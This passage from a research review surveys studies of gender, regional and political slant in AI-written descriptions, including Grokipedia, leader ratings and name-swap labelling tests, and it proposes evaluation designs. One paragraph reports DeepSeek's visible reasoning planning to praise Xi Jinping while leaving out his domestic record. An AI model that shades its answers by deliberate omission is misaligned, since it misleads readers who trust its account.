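The two older programs' summaries of women and men differed mainly in which facts they included. BART used "emotional" 33 times about women and 6 times about men, but "anxious" 30 times about men and only once about women. Its summary for one woman included the statement that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", which it left out when summarizing the same record about a man. "Unwise" appeared 12 times for women and 5 times for men, too few for the difference to be statistically significant. Rickman points out that a single sentence like the one about unwise decisions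 could still affect how a care worker treats someone.

Llama 3's result differs from that of Wan and Chang, who tested a model of the same name and size and found a clear gap in favour of men. Their model wrote about invented people from a one-line description, whereas Rickman gave Llama 3 at least 200 words of facts and asked for a summary. The two studies also measured different things, but they suggest that it makes little sense to call a model biased or unbiased without naming the task.

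### Gaps that favour women

Several of the studies described so far found gaps in women's favour, including more agentic words for women in two of the six kinds of letter. Other research has found that models sometimes write about women more often than men. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) had ten models write stories about people in 106 occupations. Typically, from 65 to over 80 per cent of the characters were female. At least 80 per cent of the stories were about women in 35 occupations, and about men in only 5. Most of the lawyers were women, although people see the occupation as neutral or slightly male.

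In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, by contrast, models writing media texts included more men. The prompt language may partly explain the difference. Outside the United States, the shift towards men appeared mainly in local languages and was much smaller with English prompts. Both studies measured who appears in a text rather than how the text portrays them, so neither is evidence of framing slant.

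Models may also judge women's actions more leniently than men's. In-Mind's *Blaming the biased bot?* describes research by Fulgu and Capraro (2024) in which ChatGPT-4 was more likely to condone violence by a woman against a man than the reverse. It also reports that models cast women in stereotypically male roles more readily than men in stereotypically female ones. The article presents both findings as possible side effects of attempts to correct bias against women.

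For political biographies, the finding about violence suggests a test that the letter studies don't include. Recommendation letters rarely mention wrongdoing, but many politicians have been involved in scandals. An evaluator could match men and women with similar scandals and check whether the model uses softer verbs, adds more excuses or leaves out more details for one sex. Without this test, an evaluation modeled on the letter studies would detect weak praise for women well but often miss harsh criticism of men.

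### Named women in politics and science

Research on how current models describe named women is scarce. No published study appears to have taken models released in 2026, had them write about matched men and women in politics, science or another expert field, and compared the framing. The nearest studies each lack something important:

- *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* covered real politicians, but it used much older models and single words instead of whole texts.
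- *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used real members of the European Parliament, but the models had to classify them rather than describe them.
- *Algorithmic Electability* (2026) had six models evaluate 18 political candidates, 540 times in all, on qualities such as leadership and competence. The candidates were invented, and the study varied their sexual orientation, gender identity and style of leadership.
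- The comparison of Wikipedia and Grokipedia covered 1,394 real politicians but looked at ideology, not gender.

The study of the European Parliament shows that a fairly recent model can link political style with gender. Its researchers examined 200 cases in which GPT-4o misidentified a politician's sex with maximum confidence. The model's explanations often cited assertive, formal or analytical text as a sign of a man, and an interest in social or environmental issues as a sign of a woman. Because all 200 cases were mistakes, they don't show how often the model reasons this way. They also don't show that GPT-4o would call a woman less assertive when told who she is.

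#### What invented people can stand in for

Tests with invented people are a reasonable guide to how a model might describe someone it has little information about, such as a first-time candidate for a local council or a junior researcher. The early letter studies suggest that the model may fill gaps in its information with stereotypes.

Tests with invented people are a poor guide to how models describe a prime minister or a Nobel laureate, because slant could be either weaker or stronger for a real person. A model has many facts about a famous woman, which may leave less room for stereotypes. But it has also learned from thousands of articles about her, and if those focus on her clothes and her children, the model may too. An invented minister has no press coverage for a model to learn slant from. These tests also can't show which facts a model selects from memory.

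Disguised real people are a useful middle case, but the existing studies don't deal with politics. "Actor" and "actress" were among the most typical nouns in the letters based on Wikipedia biographies, which suggests that many of the subjects were entertainers. Rickman's records described frail people in their eighties. Neither group resembles finance ministers, whose biographies are largely about decisions, results and disputes over who deserves credit.

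An evaluator could connect the two kinds of evidence by testing the same people in two ways. The model would write about each politician first from male and female versions of a fact sheet without the name or other identifying details, then from the same sheet with the real name restored. A gap between the male and female versions would show the effect of gender cues alone. If the gap between matched women and men widened when the names were restored, the extra slant would probably come from what the model had learned about those people. The main difficulty would be disguising the politicians well enough, as it is when hiding names from an LLM judge.

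## What evaluations have found about region and politics

Research on region and politics covers more real people than research on gender, but little of it examines how models describe them. Some studies score descriptions or biographies. Others ask a model to rate a leader or to label sentences that differ only in the name. Ratings and labels are weaker evidence of framing slant because they are not the text a reader would see.

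### Descriptions of political figures in six languages

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* is the broadest study of written descriptions, covering 3,991 politically relevant people, from heads of state to activists. The researchers gave 19 models, most of them released in 2024, prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden" in one or more of the six official languages of the United Nations. Each model then rated how positive its own description was, following the two-step design described earlier.

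The researchers also tagged people with political labels, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and compared the average scores for each label. They adjusted the averages to account for languages in which models were more favorable to everyone, so the results show only relative preferences.

Models writing in English, French or Spanish were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and environmentalism. In Russian, they were relatively favourable to people critical of the West. The country where a model was made had a similar influence, which added to that of the language. Compared with Chinese models writing in Chinese, American models writing in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

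Models from the same country also differed from one another. Among American models, Google's Gemini was relatively favourable to people with progressive values, while xAI's Grok was relatively favourable to those who stressed national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

It is unclear how much of this slant was in the descriptions themselves, because each model scored its own descriptions in their original language. A model could write equally neutral paragraphs about an activist in English and Chinese but score the Chinese one as more critical. The scoring prompt also named the person, which could have influenced the scores. Hiding the names and having native speakers check the scores would help with both problems.

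The scores also measure tone, so they cannot show which words or facts made a description favourable. But the researchers have published their data, which another team could use to look for differences in framing.

### Grokipedia and Wikipedia on American politicians

The most recent evidence on AI-written biographies comes from Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*. They compared how Grokipedia and Wikipedia described 1,162 Democratic and Republican politicians in February 2026 and 1,614 in November, five days after the midterm elections. A classifier estimated, for each sentence, the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. The score for a biography is

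lean = average probability for conservatives − average probability for liberals

In February, Grokipedia's biography leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89 per cent of the Republicans, by 0.126 on average. For Democrats, 53 per cent of the biographies moved right, and the average shift was only 0.001. Grokipedia's biographies of Democrats still differed from Wikipedia's. Both probabilities were about 0.04 higher, and the two increases cancelled out.

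Koch and Posztos attribute the difference between the parties to ideology. For 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, they used DW-NOMINATE, a score based on voting records that runs from about −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). In November, a one-point increase in this score went with an increase in lean of 0.437 on Grokipedia and 0.210 on Wikipedia. Grokipedia's lean therefore rose 2.08 times as steeply (95 per cent interval 1.99 to 2.17). The gap between the two encyclopedias followed this line:

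shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

A positive shift means that Grokipedia leans further right than Wikipedia.

| Ideology score | Predicted shift |
|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.07 |
| −0.3 | 0.00 |
| 0 | +0.07 |
| +0.3 | +0.14 |
| +0.6 | +0.20 |

The researchers conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party. But under the formula, a politician at +0.6 moves right about three times as far as one at −0.6 moves left, which suggests a general shift to the right as well. The size of this imbalance depends on where the scale puts its zero, though, and zero on a voting scale is not a natural definition of neutrality.

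Grokipedia apparently rewrote many of its articles in March 2026, but the average shifts for the politicians sampled in February were almost the same in November.

The study found no sign that Grokipedia gave extra help to politicians backed by its owner, Elon Musk. The 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee spent at least $100,000 had an average shift of 0.172. For 31 Republicans in comparable races without that money, it was 0.156. With so few people, the test cannot rule out an extra shift of up to 0.072, half the average shift for other Republicans.

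#### Taking sides or describing positions

Koch and Posztos warn that their classifier cannot tell an author who takes a politician's side from one who describes the politician's positions. Their main example is Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, who signed a law in 2019 banning abortion after a fetal heartbeat is detectable. Wikipedia only reports the signing, while Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The estimated probability that the author supports conservatives is almost 0 for Wikipedia's version and almost 1 for Grokipedia's. Yet the phrase may accurately describe DeWine's views, even though "pro-life" is the term that opponents of abortion prefer.

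This could affect the main result. Suppose, for example, that the classifier gives a lean of 0.9 to every neutral sentence about a conservative policy and 0 to every other sentence. If such sentences make up 10 per cent of a Wikipedia biography and 20 per cent of the Grokipedia version, the lean will double from 0.09 to 0.18, although neither author takes a side.

Two of the study's checks do not remove this problem. The first found the steeper rise on Grokipedia even among pairs of articles of similar length, but such articles can still devote different amounts of space to policy. The second found that typical Republican phrases were more common in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans, but a neutral account of Republican policies would also contain more of these phrases.

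Writing more about a politician's ideology is a choice about what to make prominent, so it could count as framing. But it differs from endorsing that ideology, and a developer would need to fix it differently. The researchers say that distinguishing the two requires labelling individual sentences. Human coders could mark whether each sentence reports a position or supports it, then compare how the two encyclopedias report the same vote.

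Political lean also differs from tone towards the person. A biography of a Democrat could lean right if it is hostile and left if it is admiring. Vlahos and colleagues had judges score tone instead of lean, and found Grokipedia more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties. That fits the results for Republicans, but neither study shows whether other models would write biographies the same way.

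### Praise and conflict in article introductions

Introductions deserve separate attention because they are often the only part of an article that people read. In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label each sentence of an introduction for praise and for a focus on conflict or controversy. They calculated the share of sentences with each label and correlated the shares across the two encyclopedias. The Grokipedia articles date from the site's first week, in October and November 2025.

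| Subject | Articles | Correlation for praise | Correlation for conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 170 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Geopolitics | 145 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Conspiracy theories | 59 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

The two encyclopedias tended to praise the same subjects, though less consistently in US politics. Several introductions stood out because Grokipedia praised the subject more and emphasized conflict less. They included those on Donald Trump, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth, all elected or appointed as Republicans.

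The correlations are a poor test of slant. They compare rankings, so they would not fall if Grokipedia added the same amount of praise to every article. Grokipedia also copied some Wikipedia articles word for word, especially popular ones, and any copies in the sample would have raised the correlations.

The named examples are suggestive, but the researchers chose them because they were extreme. A proper test would calculate the average change in praise and conflict for all the Republicans and all the Democrats, with a margin of error for the difference between the parties. Measuring praise and conflict separately is worth copying because an introduction can become more flattering by adding compliments or leaving out disputes.

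### Ratings of world leaders

Studies that use ratings can cover more countries. Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, asked eight models about the leaders of 197 states, in English and Mandarin. Their 39 questions came from opinion surveys and included whether the model approved of a leader's handling of the economy and whether the leader "can get things done". The models had to choose an answer from 1 to 4, which the researchers converted to a scale from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable):

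FavScore = average of (answer − 2.5) / 1.5

The table averages the published scores of the eight models.

| | English | Mandarin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian leaders | −0.07 | 0.10 | +0.17 |
| Democratic leaders | 0.11 | 0.21 | +0.10 |
| Gap in favour of democratic leaders | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.06 |

All eight models rated authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin. But most also rated democratic leaders higher, so more than half of the increase for authoritarian leaders reflects a general tendency to answer more favourably in Mandarin. The gap between the two kinds of leader narrowed in six models and widened slightly in the other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. The average narrowing was 0.06, or about a tenth of a point on the original four-point scale.

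The preference for democratic leaders is not in itself evidence of slant, because a leader who imprisons opponents may deserve a lower rating. The change between languages is more informative because a leader's record is the same in both, although a translated question may not mean quite the same thing. The researchers asked each question only once per leader, model and language, and they caution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 often refused to answer.

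Forced ratings also differ from ordinary use, as Rozado (2025) argues in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*. One part of the leader study came closer to an everyday request by asking "Who is a [nationality] role model?" for 222 nationalities. Of the political figures the models named, 36 per cent were authoritarian when the prompt was in English and 42 per cent when it was in Mandarin. The models may have taken "role model" to mean an important historical figure. When the prompt defined the term, they named fewer authoritarian figures, but the pattern did not disappear.

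#### Whether models favour leaders from their own country

For *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), Chang, Weener and colleagues had four models rate six leaders on a scale of 1 to 5 in March 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, rated Xi Jinping higher than GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral did, but it consistently rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, higher than Xi. Mistral, which is French, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

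Whether DeepSeek favoured Xi therefore depends on what its ratings of him are compared with. Comparing Xi with Macron mixes the model's preferences with differences between the two men's records. Comparing several models' ratings of Xi keeps the person the same. This is better evidence that DeepSeek was unusually favourable to him, though it does not show which model was right.

*What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) tested whether models gave higher scores to leaders from the country where the models were developed and found no significant effect. Alibaba's Qwen, for instance, did not appear to favour Chinese leaders.

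DeepSeek and GPT-4o also rated Xi more favourably in Chinese than in English, and DeepSeek rated him highest in the simplified script of mainland China. Chang and colleagues report that nearly all such differences were statistically significant. But with hundreds or thousands of answers from each model, even a trivial difference can be significant. Six leaders are also too few to support a general claim about regions.

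A rating can also miss omissions, the kind of slant that matters most in a biography. Before one answer about Xi, DeepSeek's visible reasoning included a plan to "acknowledge his role in China's development" while avoiding comment on his domestic policies. A description that followed this plan would praise him and leave out much of his record.

### Labels that change with the name

The largest study of politicians' names, by Elbouanani and colleagues, asked models to label sentences rather than write or rate. A typical sentence might say that a politician listened to residents at a town hall and proposed solutions. The model had to label the leadership described in the sentence as excellent, good, bad or catastrophic. The sentence contained all the evidence needed, so changing the politician's name should not have changed the label.

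#### How the bias score works

The researchers calculated the score in four steps. The numbers here are invented.

1. They gave each label a value, from 4 for "excellent" to 1 for "catastrophic", and multiplied it by the probability that the model assigned to that label. If a model gives "excellent" a probability of 0.3, "good" 0.6 and "bad" 0.1, the raw score is 4 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.1 = 3.2.
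2. They compared this with the scores for the same sentence with every other politician's name in it. If the average is 3.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the politician's score for the sentence is (3.2 − 3.1) / 0.2 = +0.5.
3. They averaged the politician's scores over about 1,000 sentences.
4. They averaged the results over four tasks, which covered leadership, the purpose of a policy, ethical misconduct and the sentiment of a sentence.

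A score above zero means a name attracts more favourable labels than the average politician's name. The researchers scored 984 politicians in English, Russian and Chinese, using 16 models with publicly available weights.

The second step makes different sentences comparable, but the resulting score doesn't show how far the labels moved. With a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 0.2, a score of +0.5 would mean a change of only 0.01 on the four-point scale. Replacing all names with "X" did not significantly change how accurately the models labelled the sentences, which suggests the effect on actual labels was usually small.

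#### Left-wing and right-wing politicians

Left-wing, centre-left and centrist politicians had an average score of 0.040, compared with −0.052 for right-wing and far-right politicians. The direction was the same in all three languages, but not in every task. Far-right politicians scored slightly above the others on leadership (0.017 against −0.003) but well below them when the models judged the purpose of a policy (−0.131 against 0.017), where the less favourable labels were "populism" and "lobbying".

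The overall difference between left and right is large by the usual statistical standard, which compares it with the spread of the politicians' average scores. Averaging over thousands of sentences removes most of the random variation from those scores, so a small but consistent effect can look large.

Women scored higher than men (0.075 against −0.019), and the ten politicians with the highest leadership scores were all women. Part of the gender gap may reflect politics, since women made up 32 per cent of the left-wing politicians but 12 per cent of the far-right ones. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that this overlap explains only about a tenth of either the gender gap or the political gap.

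These results do not show that a model would write a kinder biography of a woman or a left-wing politician, and Elbouanani and colleagues warn against applying them to text that models write freely. A politician's conviction for corruption should not affect the label on an unrelated sentence, but it belongs in their biography.

#### Western and poorer countries

The regional results come from a separate test of countries rather than their leaders. The researchers put the names of 228 countries and territories into sentences about matters such as diplomatic promises, humanitarian crises and breaches of international law. Western industrialised countries scored 0.277 on average, compared with −0.053 for the Global South, a loose term for the generally poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Sweden scored highest (0.62) and North Korea lowest (−1.26).

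Which countries scored poorly depended on the task. On diplomatic credibility and humanitarian resilience, African countries and parts of Asia scored poorly, while most of Latin America was close to neutral. When the models judged the seriousness of violations of international law, the United States, Britain, China and Russia all had unfavourable scores. A single regional average would not have shown this difference between poor countries and great powers.

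English prompts produced the largest deviations from zero. China and Russia scored lower in their own languages than in English, whereas the rating studies found that Xi scored higher in Chinese than in English. The studies used different models and tasks, and an unfavourable view of a country need not extend to its leader.

Applying the country results to individual politicians assumes that a model's associations with Kenya, for example, carry over to Kenya's finance minister, which is plausible but untested. In the study, the pairs of politicians whom the models treated most alike, such as the Polish politicians Piotr Zgorzelski and Piotr Grzymowicz, often shared little except a first name. This suggests that when a model has little information about someone, the name itself may influence its output. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that names of Russian or Hungarian origin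 received lower scores than Western ones, even after accounting for political differences.

### Regime, press freedom or thin sources

If models describe African ministers less favourably than European ones, the reason could be differences in how their countries are governed, what the press can publish, or how much information exists about the ministers.

Regime and region are hard to separate in the country scores. The lowest-scoring places after North Korea were the Gaza Strip and Syria, and the highest-scoring were rich Nordic democracies. Comparing Western countries with the Global South therefore also compares peace with war, wealth with poverty and democracy with dictatorship. These differences affect what leaders do, which an accurate biography should report.

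Journalists publish more criticism of their governments where the press is free, so a model trained on their work may learn more about the failings of democratic leaders. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (2025) found that six models underestimated press freedom, especially in freer countries, and offers a similar explanation. Censorship removes criticism from the texts a model might learn from, so the model may learn less about the failings of leaders in censored countries.

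The best evidence on censorship comes from six studies by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), published in *Nature* as *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. According to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs*, in one audit GPT-5.5 was asked about politics in 38 countries, in English and in each country's main language. The less open a country's media, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable to those in power than the English answer. Both answers are about the same country, so differences in leaders' records cannot explain the gap between them. Waight and colleagues acknowledge in the abstract that the link with press freedom across countries is a correlation, so they also looked for state-controlled media in training data and ran experiments on how it affects a model.

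Researchers disagree about whether training data is the main cause. Bladon (2026) argues in *It's the humans, not the data* that geopolitical bias originates in post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour. But Elbouanani and colleagues found the same regional pattern, with stronger bias, in models that had not gone through post-training.

Thin sources limit the studies as well as the models, because the samples leave out the politicians for whom a lack of information matters most. Vlahos and colleagues had to leave out most politicians because they lacked an entry in Wikipedia or Grokipedia. Hadad and colleagues estimated that a Wikipedia article with few readers had a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing in early Grokipedia, compared with 83 per cent for the most-read articles. The study of descriptions in six languages included only people with a Wikipedia summary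 in all six, and its researchers say that Africans were under-represented.

No single comparison can separate the explanations, but several together could.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Regime | Match leaders on type of government as well as office, term and record | The regional gap shrinks |
| Press freedom | Request each leader's biography in English and in the national language | The national-language version is more favourable mainly where the state controls the media |
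| Thin sources | Compare biographies written from memory with those written from equally detailed fact sheets | The gap shrinks when the model has a fact sheet, most of all for little-known people |
| The country's name | Change only the country in an invented leader's fact sheet | A gap appears although all the other facts are the same |

Uruguay and Portugal, for example, are both small, stable democracies, so a difference in how AI models write about their finance ministers would be harder to attribute to the type of government.

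The fact-sheet test is the hardest to interpret because a fact sheet both supplies missing information and gives the model an alternative to slanted press coverage. If the gap shrinks equally for famous and little-known people, thin sources are unlikely to be the main cause. The evaluator also has to compile equally good fact sheets for every region, perhaps from parliamentary records or local newspapers, or the test will reproduce the problem it is meant to measure.

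### Leaders and experts from Africa, Asia and Latin America

Some studies now include many politicians from outside the West, but they don't measure framing. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) collected 108,125 social media posts by 216 politicians in 27 countries, including Ethiopia, Nigeria, Indonesia, Pakistan and Mexico. It used the posts to test models' political positions, not how models describe the politicians. The ratings of 197 leaders cover every region, but the main results group those leaders by type of government.

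There is even less research on experts. The study of descriptions in six languages included economists, physicists and historians, but only very prominent ones, and did not report their results by region. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how models describe, say, Kenyan and Canadian economists with similar careers. Such a study could match people on field, seniority and publications. Citation counts alone would be a poor measure of merit, because researchers at well-known Western universities may be cited more for the same work.

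Evidence on gender and region together comes from stories about fictional characters. For *Insidious by Design* (2026), researchers had four models complete stories about South African characters. The paper reports that the models often placed characters with Black African names in townships, the segregated districts created under apartheid, and defined them by the obstacles they had to overcome. White characters' stories focused more on their futures. The models also gave men and women different degrees of agency, and the same story often contained both racial and gender stereotypes.

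*From Anger to Joy* (2025) asked models to predict emotions while playing a man or a woman from a particular country. The models predicted anger and shame more often for men, and sadness and fear more often for women.

A story about overcoming hardship may sound admiring, so a tone score could miss the pattern in the South African stories. The same pattern would appear in biographies if a model opened an African minister's with a poor childhood and a European minister's with economic policy. An evaluator would need the interaction test described earlier, with matched men and women in several regions, to find out whether this happens more to women. The 984 politicians in the labelling study included only about 200 women, so dividing them by region would leave small groups. Few women have held some senior posts, so the evaluator may have to include deputy ministers, central bank governors or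 members of parliament to find enough people.
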